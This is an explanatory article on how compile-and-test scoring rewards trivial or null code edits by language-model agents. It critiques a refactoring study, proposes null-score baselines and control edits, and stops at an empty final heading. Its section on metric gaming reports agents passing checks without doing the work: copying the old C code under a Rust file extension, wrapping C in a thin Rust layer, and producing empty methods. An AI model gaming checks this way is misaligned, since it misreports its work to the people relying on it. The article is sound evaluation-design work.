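# Metric gaming in automated code editing: when compile-and-test scores reward trivial edits

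## What compile-and-test scoring measures

Automated code editing is the use of software to change existing source code. The software is now usually a large language model, often running as an agent that can open files, run commands and revise its work before returning a result. People use these tools to fix bugs, add features, make programs faster, move code to a newer version of a language or to another language, and refactor, which means changing the structure of code to make it easier to read or maintain without changing what it does. In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) sorted developers' discussions on Stack Overflow and GitHub into eight kinds of task, with refactoring separate from performance optimisation, and noted that existing benchmarks mostly cover bug fixing. Moves between versions and languages vary widely in size. *JMigBench* (2026) covers moves from Java 8 to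 Java 11, while in *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs such as rewriting an entire C library in Rust.

Under the compile-and-test criterion, an edit succeeds if the edited program compiles and passes its test suite. Evaluators often use this criterion for bug repair and new features, which require a change in what the program does. They often use it for refactoring, speeding up and migrating code as well, even though these tasks start from a working program and require a behaviour-preserving edit, meaning that the program still does the same thing for every input its users can give it.

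### What the compiler and the tests check

A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. It will reject a missing bracket or, in Java and C++, an undeclared variable or a piece of text where the code needs a number. Python normally has no separate compilation step, so many of these faults surface only when the faulty line runs. Evaluators decide by convention whether to count such a fault as a compile error or a failed test, and the edit fails either way. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) counted seven classes of Python error as compile errors, among them undefined names and missing modules, because a Java or C++ compiler would have rejected the same mistakes. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) does the reverse and treats a Java build error as a failed test.

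A test suite is a collection of short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so it checks behaviour only on those inputs. A University of Washington lecture (2014) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra as saying that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) notes that whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer the question in every case, so tests are used as a substitute.

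Neither compiling code nor running its tests measures how well it is structured. A program written as one tangled thousand-line function can compile and pass every test. Ordinary tests don't measure speed either, unless someone has set a time limit.

### Two roles for a test

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) established much of how bug repair is now scored. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each developer's change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists several successors that extend the format to other languages, issues that include images, and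 longer jobs.

The procedure uses two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original program and must pass after the edit, which is evidence that the edit achieved its purpose. A pass-to-pass test passes on the original program and must still pass afterwards, which is evidence that the edit didn't break existing behavior. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that earlier functions still work.

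A small example shows how much depends on the fail-to-pass test. A shop charges 4 for delivery, charges nothing on orders of 50 or more, and adds 5 for express service. Its code has ten lines:

```python
def delivery_fee(prices, express):
    total = sum(prices)
    if express:
        if total >= 50:
            return 5
        return 9
    else:
        if total > 50:
            return 0
        return 4
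```

It has two tests:

```python
def test_small_express_order():
    assert delivery_fee([20, 10], True) == 9

def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert delivery_fee([30, 20], False) == 0
```

Line eight has `>` where the shop's rule needs `>=`, so a customer whose order totals exactly 50 pays 4 more than they should. The test of the small express order passes, but the test of the order of exactly 50 fails. If the task is to fix this bug, an agent that returns the function unchanged fails.

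Suppose a developer adds the missing equals sign, and the next request is to state the threshold of 50 once instead of twice (the two copies had come to differ, which caused the bug). This refactoring task uses the same function and the same two tests. Both tests already pass, so they are pass-to-pass tests, and the unedited function already meets the compile-and-test criterion. A fail-to-pass test is hard to write for this request because it would normally detect a change in behaviour, and refactoring must leave behaviour unchanged. Tasks that prescribe a new interface are an exception, since a test can call a function that does not exist yet. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), 64% of the refactoring tasks explicitly specify an interface. The exception does not apply to the delivery request, which specifies no interface.

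An agent might answer it by returning the function unchanged, or by renaming `total` to `amount`, or by restructuring the code like this:

```python
def delivery_fee(prices, express):
    fee = 0 if sum(prices) >= 50 else 4
    if express:
        fee += 5
    return fee
```

| Edit | Change to the text | Places that state the threshold | Compiles | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
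| One variable renamed | `total` becomes `amount` on three lines | 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Restructured | Ten lines become five | 1 | Yes | 2 of 2 |

All three versions pass the criterion, but only the restructured one does what the developer asked for. Returning the program unchanged is a null edit. The rename is a trivial edit because it changes the program's text without making the requested change or improving the property the task names. Whether a rename is trivial depends on the task. If the developer had asked for more informative names and the variable had been called `x`, renaming it could have been the whole job.

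A benchmark's null score is the score it gives to the null edit, which leaves the code unchanged. Here, the null score is zero for the bug fix and full marks for the refactoring. Hong and colleagues describe the same problem in migration, where an untouched project can score as well on tests as a perfectly migrated one.

### Why evaluators use it all the same

Compile-and-test scoring is cheap and needs no human judge. Jimenez and colleagues say coding tasks appeal to benchmark builders partly because unit tests make solutions easy to verify. *SWE-Factory* (2025) reports that the exit code of a test run, the number a process returns when it ends, accurately reflects whether the tests passed, so nobody has to read a log. If the tests are stable, the same edit also gets the same verdict when another laboratory scores it later.

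Human assessment has none of these advantages, and researchers use it sparingly. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies and found human feedback in 13 of them, with 3 to 60 participants. They also found no consistent definition of "accuracy" across the studies. Given these problems, a rule that anyone can rerun is attractive.

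Compile-and-test scoring detects broken edits, which language models do produce. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested nine models on 1,099 refactorings from 18 Java projects. Edits by the best model, DeepSeek-V3, compiled and passed the tests in 50% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o-mini and less than 4% for each of the six smaller coding models. The faults in a sample of GPT-4o-mini's failures were often elementary, such as undefined variables or methods moved into files that did not exist.

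Those models are old by now, but stronger ones still break code when the job is large. Hong and colleagues ran eight frontier models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 migrations of whole projects. In 252 of 520 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke some behaviour. On one web application, four different models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The check they failed concerned the form of the site's addresses, and the error would have broken every existing bookmark and shared link. A reviewer reading the new code could easily have overlooked it, which is a good reason for evaluations to keep the tests even when they add other measures.

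### Metric gaming without a culprit

Metric gaming is a rise in a score without a rise in what the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a tool that responded to every refactoring request with a rename would get a high compile-and-test score on tasks like the delivery example. This would be metric gaming even if the tool's makers had never heard of the benchmark. Metric gaming can happen in at least three ways.

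A system may make small edits by default. The experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues comes close to isolating this case, because the agent had no access to the tests and so could hardly have been exploiting them. It was told to improve the maintainability of 24,620 solutions to programming-contest problems. Without further guidance, its edits passed in 62% of cases in C++, 77% in Java and 82% in Python. Only 18%, 34% and 34% both passed and raised the file's CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10 produced by a commercial tool. So in each language, between 44% and 48% of runs passed without raising that score. Renaming a variable made up 41% of the agent's refactoring operations in Java and 57% in Python. However, CodeHealth is only a proxy for maintainability, and some of the files had little room to improve (the median Python file started at 9).

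It is less clear how strong this default is outside such an experiment. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied coding agents' commits to open-source Java projects and found a much weaker tendency toward low-level edits. These made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings, compared with 24.4% of those by humans, and renaming a variable, the most frequent single operation, accounted for 7.6%. Agents in real projects work on different code and usually under more specific instructions, which may explain part of the difference. Other researchers share the concern about trivial edits. Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring with LLMs*, suspected that some of their passing edits were minimal changes such as renames.

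Selection or training can produce the same habit in a system that did not start with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes renames and restructurings equally often, and that 98% of the renames and 70% of the restructurings pass the tests. If its developers keep only the edits that pass and train the next version on them, renames make up 58% of the training examples. Renames gain this share because they are less likely to break the code, even if the developers never meant to favour them, and a second round would increase it further.

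A system may also find out how the scoring works and exploit it. Some submissions to Hong and colleagues' benchmark look like examples of this. In some, the supposedly new file was the old C code, copied word for word under a different file extension. Others used a thin layer of Rust that passed every call to the original C. Altogether, 30 of the 520 runs passed every fixed check without completing the migration.

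Not all 30 should be read as attempts to cheat. Five came from a single project in which the agents had rewritten the C in Rust statement by statement, keeping the manual memory management that the move was supposed to replace. An evaluator can rarely tell from the finished edit whether the agent was trying to cheat. Xu and colleagues found that a pair of cooperating agents sometimes produced empty methods that compiled and passed the tests, and described this as overfitting to the tests. An empty method might equally come from a weak default, from selection or from a deliberate search. To call it deliberate, an evaluator would want a record of what the agent did, including, for instance, whether it looked for the tests or altered them. *SWE Atlas* checks that the agent has not modified any test files.

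The right remedy depends on why the agent makes small edits. If they are only a default, better instructions may be enough to change it. When Hagatulah and colleagues gave their agent a tool that reported specific defects, the share of edits that passed and raised CodeHealth rose to between 43% and 60%, although the agent was then working towards the same score used to evaluate it. Instructions will do less if training keeps rewarding small edits, or if the agent is looking for ways around them. Whatever the cause, the score in a results table overstates the improvement.

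To show that an edit improved code, an evaluator must add something to the compile-and-test criterion. One candidate is a target check, which confirms that the edited code contains the requested change. In the delivery example, it would count the places where the threshold is written. Another is an outcome measure, which directly measures the property the edit was meant to improve, such as running time or ease of maintenance. Outcome measures have their own errors. For example, when an evaluator times two identical copies of a program, one will usually appear slightly faster. This difference is the noise floor, and a reported speedup no larger than the noise floor is not evidence that the edit made the program faster.

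## A refactoring study that raised the problem

In an experiment at Polytechnique Montréal, Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues tested which kind of instruction gets the best refactoring from a language model. Their least specific instruction did worst when people judged the edits, but about as well as the others, or better, when the edits only had to compile and pass tests. The researchers came to suspect that the model was making trivial edits. This would explain the mismatch, but they never checked for such edits, and some of their own figures are evidence against the explanation.

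Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025 and published a journal version in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2026. They tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Evaluators may no longer test those models, but they still use the scoring rule, so the case is worth examining in detail.

### Five instructions and two sets of code

The study started from Martin Fowler's book *Refactoring*, which catalogues 61 types of refactoring. One of them, Extract Variable, stores part of a long expression in a named variable. Another, Pull Up Method, moves a method that several classes share into their common parent. For each type, Fowler describes the purpose and the steps, and gives a small before-and-after example.

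These 61 examples made up the textbook set. They average fewer than four lines, and some are only fragments (one shows nothing but a function's header, before and after a change of name), so nobody could run tests on them. Two researchers compared the models' edits with Fowler's own versions instead. Working independently, they judged 229 edits from each model, all from one randomly chosen run. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for one model and 0.77 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (They also let each model judge the other's edits, and both accepted too many.)

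The second set held 53 refactorings that developers had made in two Java projects, the parser generator ANTLR4 and the testing framework JUnit. These covered only 11 of the 61 types. All the original versions compiled. For this set, a script put the model's code into the original file, compiled the project and ran its test suite. The researchers counted tests that had not failed before the edit, so the projects' own suites supplied pass-to-pass tests.

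Each model received up to five kinds of instruction:

- **Name only:** apply Extract Variable, for instance, to this code.
- **Name and examples:** the same, with two worked examples.
- **Name and steps:** the same, with Fowler's steps.
- **Name and rule:** the same, with a formal pattern of the kind that refactoring detectors use. The pattern for renaming a method, for example, is that one method has disappeared and another with a similar body has appeared.
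- **Aim only:** no refactoring named. The model read a general statement of what refactoring is for and had to return a refactored version.

The researchers left the worked examples out of the textbook test because those examples came from the same book. The researchers had rules for only 46 of the 61 types.

### The two results side by side

| Instruction | Judged successful, GPT-4o-mini | Judged successful, DeepSeek-V3 | Compiled, GPT-4o-mini | Compiled, DeepSeek-V3 | New failing tests, GPT-4o-mini | New failing tests, DeepSeek-V3 |
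|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 54.1% | 90.2% | 51.1% | 38.6% | 0.807 | 0 |
| Name and examples | – | – | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0.176 | 0 |
| Name and steps | 83.6% | 100% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 0.171 | 0 |
| Name and rule | 67.4% | 100% | 41.5% | 38.0% | 0.190 | 0 |
| Aim only | 29.5% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 46.5% | 0.004 | 0.060 |

The human judgement columns cover the textbook set, and the other columns cover the real code. The last two columns give the average number of new failing tests.

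With the aim-only instruction, people judged 18 of GPT-4o-mini's 61 edits successful, and 22 of DeepSeek-V3's. The other four instructions all did much better. On real code, though, DeepSeek-V3's edits compiled most often with the aim-only instruction, and GPT-4o-mini's broke almost no tests. Someone who saw only the compilation and test results might well have picked it as the best of the five.

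Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues were wary of these good results. They wrote that because the model has no specific refactoring to target, the results may come from "minimal changes" such as variable renaming, which preserve the program's behaviour but do little for its quality. This fits earlier work they cite, in which models without explicit instructions managed simple refactorings, such as renaming a method, but had more trouble with harder ones.

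They then deferred the question to their analysis of code quality. That analysis compares average length, complexity and similarity to the developers' code, but it does not count edits that only changed names. The results chapter of Chen Kuang Piao's master's thesis of May 2025, which reports the same experiment, has no such count either. So the rename explanation is a conjecture, and the published work allows only an indirect test of it.

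### Why people scored the aim-only edits so low

A good part of the low human score comes from how the judges scored, so it is weaker evidence of trivial edits than it seems. They asked whether an edit had carried out the refactoring that Fowler's example illustrates. The aim-only instruction did not tell the model which refactoring that was, so a sensible improvement of another kind counted as a failure.

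Fowler's catalogue makes the guessing even harder because it contains opposites. It includes both Extract Variable and Inline Variable, which replaces a variable with its original expression. It also includes both Replace Function with Command and Replace Command with Function. Each refactoring is right in some circumstances, and a four-line snippet may not show which one applies. A model that consistently prefers extracting variables will get Extract Variable right and Inline Variable wrong, even if it can do both well.

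As the name-only row shows, adding just the name of the refactoring raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 36.1% to 90.2%. The model could clearly do most of these refactorings but, without the name, couldn't tell which one the judges were checking for. GPT-4o-mini's score rose less, from 29.5% to 54.1%, so lack of skill probably explains more of its failures.

The paper lists 14 types of refactoring on which GPT-4o-mini succeeded under every instruction it received, which must include the aim-only one. One of the 14 is Rename Variable. The other 13 involve more than a new name, such as pulling up a method, removing dead code, or replacing nested conditions with early exits. At least 13 of the 18 aim-only successes therefore went beyond renaming. The 43 failures could still include any number of renames.

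The same exercise does not work for DeepSeek-V3 because the paper's figures for it conflict. The paper reports perfect success on 48 types, but a type can only be perfect if the aim-only edit also succeeded, and it succeeded for only 22. In the thesis, Chen Kuang Piao lists 23 perfect types, which is about as many as a score of 36.1% allows. The 48 is therefore probably an error, and the 36.1% is probably correct.

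The two results are also hard to compare because no edit went through both checks. People judged textbook fragments, while the compiler and tests ran on methods averaging 24 lines from two working projects. The study therefore contains no edit known to have passed its tests and failed with the judges. It shows that the choice of instructions made a large difference on one set of code and almost none on another set that was scored differently.

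### How much the compile-and-test figures can bear

DeepSeek-V3's best compilation rate is 5.5 percentage points above its next best. The paper's error table counts 209 attempts per run for this model across all five instructions, so each instruction had a little over 40 cases (fewer than the 53 collected), and 5.5 points is about two cases. GPT-4o-mini's aim-only edits had no such advantage. They compiled exactly as often as its edits with Fowler's steps and less often than those with the name alone.

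Its average of 0.004 new failing tests is far below the 0.807 under the name-only instruction, but practically all the failures under that instruction came from one case. The 0.807 has a standard deviation of 5.366, which is 6.6 times the average. For *n* cases with no negative values, that ratio can never exceed the square root of *n*, and it reaches that limit only when a single case supplies the whole total. Here *n* is 44, and its square root is 6.6. The figures for the examples and for the steps show the same pattern, and those for the rule nearly do.

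With GPT-4o-mini, Replace Nested Conditional with Guard Clauses, which swaps nested conditions for early exits, averaged 3.388 new failing tests, while no other refactoring type averaged more than 0.03. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues warn that a few hard refactorings may dominate the test results. GPT-4o-mini's edits under the aim-only instruction look safe largely because that instruction did not require guard clauses in code where the model kept getting them wrong. Renaming something, restructuring the method in some other way, or returning it unchanged would have avoided the failure.

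The result for DeepSeek-V3 was the opposite. It broke tests only under the aim-only instruction, and never under the instructions that named a refactoring. The average was small, 0.060, and a few cases must again account for it. But renaming a local variable in Java hardly ever changes what a program does if the result compiles, so at least some of these edits must have gone beyond renaming.

More than half of the aim-only edits failed to compile, but there is reason to think that the edits themselves did not cause many of these failures. The compilation rates are therefore weaker evidence against the rename explanation than they first seem. Renamed code should nearly always compile, but it can still fail for reasons unrelated to the renaming.

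In every DeepSeek-V3 run, 48 of the 179 attempts on ANTLR4 failed because the Java file contained text the compiler could not split into words and symbols. With GPT-4o-mini, 47 or 48 attempts failed this way in every run. The published example is a quoted string with a stray backslash at the end of a line, apparently where the code for a line break (a backslash followed by the letter n) should have been. The researchers found that both models failed on the same cases, and they attributed the errors to the models. But two different models making the same mistake on the same methods across runs suggests that the fault was in the scripts that cut the code out of each reply and wrote it into the Java file. If so, a correct rename of one of those methods would also have failed to compile, as would the original method returned unchanged.

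Other failures occurred because the models received only the code to be refactored, not the rest of the file. The models often referred to variables or methods that did not exist in the file. Some replies repeated something the class already contained, and the script inserted the duplicate. The researchers remark that their script could have checked for duplicates.

DeepSeek-V3's second through fifth runs have identical counts for every kind of compiler error message. GPT-4o-mini's second run matches its third in the same way, and its fourth matches its fifth. Models at their default settings vary their wording between replies, so independent runs would be very unlikely to match this exactly. Whatever the cause, the five-run averages probably rest on only two or three different sets of replies per model.

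### Longer code, about as complex

The quality figures for real code are the best indirect evidence, but they can support either interpretation. One of the measures, cyclomatic complexity, is roughly the number of separate paths through a piece of code, and each `if` or loop adds one.

| Version of the code | Average lines | Average cyclomatic complexity | Average method calls |
|---|---|---|---|
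| Original | 23.7 | 6.08 | 10.5 |
| Developers' refactoring | 23.7 | 5.82 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, aim only | 31.4 | 5.83 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, aim only | 28.0 | 6.05 | 11.5 |

Renaming a variable doesn't change any of the three measures. GPT-4o-mini's aim-only edits were 32% longer than the originals and contained 17% more method calls. Both increases would be expected if the model had been splitting methods up, since every new method needs its own header and a call to reach it. The aim-only edits were also longer than its edits under any other instruction, which averaged 25 to 28 lines. These results suggest that the model wasn't just making the smallest edits it could.

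But the average length could rise this much even if most edits only changed names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three quarters of the edits were renames and the rest added 30 lines each. The average would rise by 7.5 lines, almost exactly the observed increase. The standard deviation of length rose from 17.4 lines to 25.0, which suggests that some edits added much more than others. Some of the extra lines may also be comments, because the researchers counted all lines.

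More awkwardly, the averages combine edits that compiled and passed with edits that didn't, while the rename explanation is only about those that passed. Long, ambitious edits have more chances to break something, so it is quite possible that most of the growth came from failed edits and that the passing edits were mostly small. The published tables don't rule this out.

Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues raised the possibility that the aim-only edits were hollow, but argued from the same table that the instruction improves quality, mainly because complexity fell. The evidence for that is thin. GPT-4o-mini's average complexity fell by 0.26, or 4%, and DeepSeek-V3's by 0.03. They also say GPT-4o-mini slightly outperformed the developers on complexity, but the table gives 5.825 for the model and 5.820 for the developers, so the developers did better by a negligible amount.

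The standard deviations, all above 5, describe how much the methods differ from one another, so a small but consistent improvement could still exist. Detecting it would require the change in each method's complexity, which the paper doesn't report. In the thesis, Chen Kuang Piao had interpreted the figures more cautiously, reporting that no instruction produced less complex code than the developers had, and that on real code the instructions did not differ significantly from one another in complexity, length or number of calls. A change this small could come from many renames and a few real simplifications, or from thorough restructuring that moved branches around without removing any. How well complexity measures readability is a separate question.

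Similarity to the developers' code is of limited help. CodeBLEU compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two pieces of code on a scale from 0 to 1, and the aim-only edits got middling scores of 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.54 for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers did not report how the original code scored against the developers' version, so we cannot tell how far the models had moved from the original.

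### The count that would have settled it

The missing evidence is a tally of what the aim-only edits changed. A reader could compare each edit that compiled and broke no tests with the original, and record whether nothing changed, only names changed, or the structure changed. With a little over 40 cases and a compilation rate around 45%, each run has about 20 such edits per model, which one person could read in an afternoon.

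Doing the same for the name-only instruction would show whether vagueness was to blame. If renames made up most of the passing edits under the aim-only instruction but few under the name-only one, the researchers' explanation would be right. If renames were common under both, the models had a habit of renaming. If they were rare under both, the aim-only instruction had been producing real restructuring, and the judges had marked it down for being the wrong kind. It would also help to ask the judges whether these same edits improved the code, instead of whether they matched a particular entry in Fowler's catalogue.

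All this is still possible because Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues released the generated code and their scripts. When Xu and colleagues later tested the same two models, they did use an automatic refactoring detector in addition to compiling and testing the code.

Something close to the tally exists for a newer model. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java snippets more readable, fed each result back to the model for five rounds in all, and classified the changes. In the early rounds the model renamed things, but it also split code into more methods and cut comments. In later rounds it changed less and less. That is some reason to doubt that a general request for better code leads mainly to renames, at least with a model a generation or more ahead of GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt focused on naming, however, they found that the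 model could change names back and forth from one round to the next.

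## Scoring an edit that does nothing

The first step in building an evaluation, or auditing someone else's, is to measure how much credit it gives for no work. Before testing any model, the evaluator submits the null edit for every task and records the scores. This takes only computer time for the builds and tests.

The unedited code should go through every step that a model's answer would, including any script that extracts code from a reply and pastes it into a file. If the scorer rejects empty submissions before running anything, the evaluator should turn that filter off for this run, because a zero from the filter doesn't show whether the unedited code would pass the tests.

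A run with no edits can also expose faults in the scoring. If the unedited program should pass but fails, the task is not a fair test of any model. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues could have used such a run to check whether their scripts were damaging the ANTLR4 code.

### What to expect from each kind of task

| Task | Null score under the compile-and-test criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 0% | At least one fail-to-pass test fails on the original program |
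| New feature | 0% | The feature's tests need behaviour that does not exist yet |
| Refactoring | 100%, or 0% where a test calls a new interface | The existing tests already pass |
| Optimisation | 100% | Slow code gives the same answers as fast code |
| Readability | 100% | Tests do not depend on names, comments or layout |
| Version migration | 100% on the old version, anything from 0% to 100% on the new one | Some old code runs on the new version as it stands |
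| Translation to another language | 0% if only code in the new language can run, up to 100% if the old program can still run | Many tests check only a program's output |

The zeros in the first two rows depend on all-or-nothing scoring. On a SWE-bench task with the median 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, scoring by the share of tests passed would give the null edit 98%, even though the bug remains.

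For migration, the null score depends on which Java version the scorer runs. Java 11 dropped some libraries that came with Java 8. A program that uses one of them won't compile until someone edits it or adds the library, but many other programs will run unchanged. If a benchmark runs everything on Java 11, its null score is therefore the share of its programs that pass their tests without being migrated.

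In a code translation task, the old program may still be present. If the tests reach a program only through its command line or web address, the old program will get the same result as a faithful translation.

With optimisation, a scorer that also measures speed should find a speedup of 1.0 for the null edit, give or take the noise floor.

### The share of the headroom

Let s₀ be the null score and P a system's score, both as fractions of 1. The share of the available headroom that the system gained is:

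(P − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The result is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for a system that scores the same as the null edit, and negative for a system that would have scored higher by changing nothing. Cohen's kappa, the agreement statistic in the Montréal study, has the same form, with chance agreement in place of the null score.

If every test is pass-to-pass, s₀ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. No system can score higher than the null edit, and any system that attempts the requested change risks scoring lower. The best model in Xu and colleagues' refactoring benchmark passed the compile-and-test part of the scoring half the time, while returning the code unchanged should have passed it nearly every time.

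Most benchmarks that mix task types fall between the extremes. Suppose one has 60 repair tasks and 40 refactoring tasks, and none of the refactoring tests calls a new interface. The null edit scores 40%. The other rows use invented results:

| System | Repairs passed, of 60 | Refactorings passed, of 40 | Score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit | 0 | 40 | 40% | 0% |
| A: repairs bugs, returns refactoring tasks unchanged | 30 | 40 | 70% | 50% |
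| B: attempts everything | 36 | 34 | 70% | 50% |
| C: attempts everything, less skilfully | 12 | 24 | 36% | −7% |

System A fixed half the bugs and did no refactoring, but its raw score of 70% makes it look competent at most of the benchmark. The formula corrects for that, but it still gives A the same score as B, which fixed six more bugs and may have done 34 real refactorings. B loses as much for breaking six refactoring tasks as it gains from fixing the extra bugs.

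So the evaluator should also report each task type separately. On repair, A scores 50% and B scores 60%. On refactoring, the share of headroom is undefined for both, so the evaluator needs another measure for those 40 tasks.

The correction can matter for published figures too. *SWE Atlas* reports that every model it analysed would pass 60% to 80% of its refactoring tasks if only the tests counted. Since 64% of the tasks specify an interface, the null edit could pass at most 36% on tests, assuming that none of those interfaces exists beforehand and that the tests call them all. At that limit, a 60% pass rate would be only 38% of the headroom. However, *SWE Atlas* also uses a language model to grade each edit against a list of requirements, such as removing duplicated code, and the null edit should fail those.

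### Agents that pass by doing nothing

The most striking score for doing nothing comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Sierra released in 2024. In each task, an agent talks with a simulated customer and can change a database of airline bookings or shop orders. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed about 35%. The agent that returned nothing also passed 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar figure for retail, 5 tasks out of 115.

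The idle agent does well because some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The scorer compared the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, checked the agent's replies for required text. An agent could therefore pass by staying silent whenever the correct outcome left the database unchanged and the task required no text. Real agents' scores tend to fall when they must succeed on every one of several attempts, but the idle agent's score stays at 38% because it passes the same tasks each time.

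Several models have scored below 38%, the score for doing nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the 50 airline tasks, 30% for GPT-5, 20% for o3 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. If doing nothing would also have scored 38% there, Opus 4.1's gain over it was 26% of the headroom and GPT-5's was −13%. DeepSeek R1 passed five tasks, so it would have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent would pass.

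Part of the explanation is that wrong changes to the database lower the odds of success, and an agent that never acts can't make any. *SABER* (2025) estimated, for three models, that each additional deviation in database changes cut those odds by 55% to 92% on airline tasks. Also, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including incorrect answer keys, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page.

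Sierra has since repaired many tasks, but probably not this weakness. Its announcement of *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrected answers and tighter criteria, but gives no null score. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release added statements for a language model to check in only 40 of the 114 retail tasks. The airline tasks kept the database and required-text checks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, describes the same rule and notes that compliance with the airline's policy carries no weight in the score. An idle agent should therefore still pass any airline task that requires neither a database change nor a particular statement. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran the second version's standard agent on that version's 50 airline tasks and got an average score of 0.36, which is hard to interpret without a null score for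 the same version.

Scorers that use a language model as a judge need the same check. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks, according to Zhu and colleagues.

Benchmarks should keep some tasks on which doing nothing is right, because agents need to know when to refuse. A code benchmark might reasonably include a few programs that need no improvement. Im used a simple evaluator that compares whether a task called for a database change with whether one occurred, which separates a correct refusal from a missed action. If code evaluators labelled in advance which tasks need a change, they could give the null edit credit only where none is needed.

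Few benchmark builders have published a null score. In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues call for reporting the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got credit for this, because it reported how a search engine did. Among the other nine, the omission is harmless in SWE-bench Verified, where an edit that does nothing fails the fail-to-pass tests and scores zero. It matters more in KernelBench, where the task is to write faster versions of working code for graphics processors. The original code is correct by definition, so resubmitting it unchanged can lose points only on speed.

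Among newer code benchmarks, *FrontierRefactor* (2026) comes closer to publishing a null score. Its 60 tasks ask agents to make working code faster, either in place or by rewriting it in another language. It reports 0.0% strict success for baselines that use no agent. Strict success requires passing every functional check and beating the noise floor. The paper also argues that on earlier refactoring benchmarks "identity patches succeed trivially". That is a fair criticism of scoring by tests alone, but it is overstated for Xu and colleagues' benchmark, where a refactoring detector would find nothing in an unedited file.

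### Control edits beyond the null edit

Giving unchanged code a score of zero isn't enough, because a scorer can do that and still reward code that has hardly changed. The evaluator should therefore run a series of six control edits, each slightly further from the original than the last. A script can make all of them without a model. The first five don't change the program's behaviour, and all six should pass a compile-and-test criterion on a refactoring task.

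| Control edit | What the scorer is doing if it gives credit |
|---|---|
| Reformat the code | Treating any difference in the text as an edit |
| Add or change comments only | Comparing text without removing comments, or rewarding comments whatever their content |
| Rename one local variable | Treating any difference in the parsed code as an edit |
| Rename all local variables | Using the number of changed lines as evidence of work |
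| Add a helper function that nothing calls | Rewarding a larger number of functions or a lower average complexity |
| Empty a function that no test runs | Relying on the tests to protect code they never reach |

The unused helper makes the file's average complexity misleading. The original delivery function has three `if` conditions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4. The helper is one line with a complexity of 1, so adding it lowers the average to 2.5 without simplifying the delivery function.

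Emptying a function is the only control edit here that damages the program. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run during testing, can find a function that no test reaches. The script then replaces the function's body with a fixed return value so that the file still compiles. A scorer that rewards short or fast code might count this as an improvement. For its test-writing tasks, *SWE Atlas* similarly replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing, and requires the agent's new tests to fail against it.

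When the task is to improve readability, the renaming controls should use names that are no more informative than the old ones, such as `value1` in place of `total`. A scorer that gives credit for these renames is rewarding changes that don't improve readability.

An evaluator who rejects only files identical to the original would miss many of these edits, because a single extra space makes a file different. Running both versions through the same formatter before comparing them removes most formatting differences. Comparing syntax trees, which represent code as the compiler parses it, also ignores changes to comments. A renamed variable still produces a different tree unless the comparison uses an algorithm that recognises renames.

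*FrontierRefactor* reports strict success and an overall score from 0 to 1.5. Unchanged code gets 0. On tasks where the agent edits code in place, the scorer compares syntax trees and ignores whitespace and comments, so the first two control edits should also get 0. Any other edit that passes the functional checks gets 0.5 plus half its speedup, with the speedup capped at 2. Renaming a variable changes the tree but leaves the speedup at about 1.0, so by this formula it would earn about 1.0 out of 1.5.

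A tool that renamed one variable in each of the 30 in-place tasks and skipped the 30 rewrites in another language would average about 0.5 over the whole benchmark. The six agents tested averaged between 0.71 and 0.86. A rename doesn't make code faster, so the tool should score zero under strict success, the only result that *FrontierRefactor* treats as authoritative.

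## Detecting trivial edits

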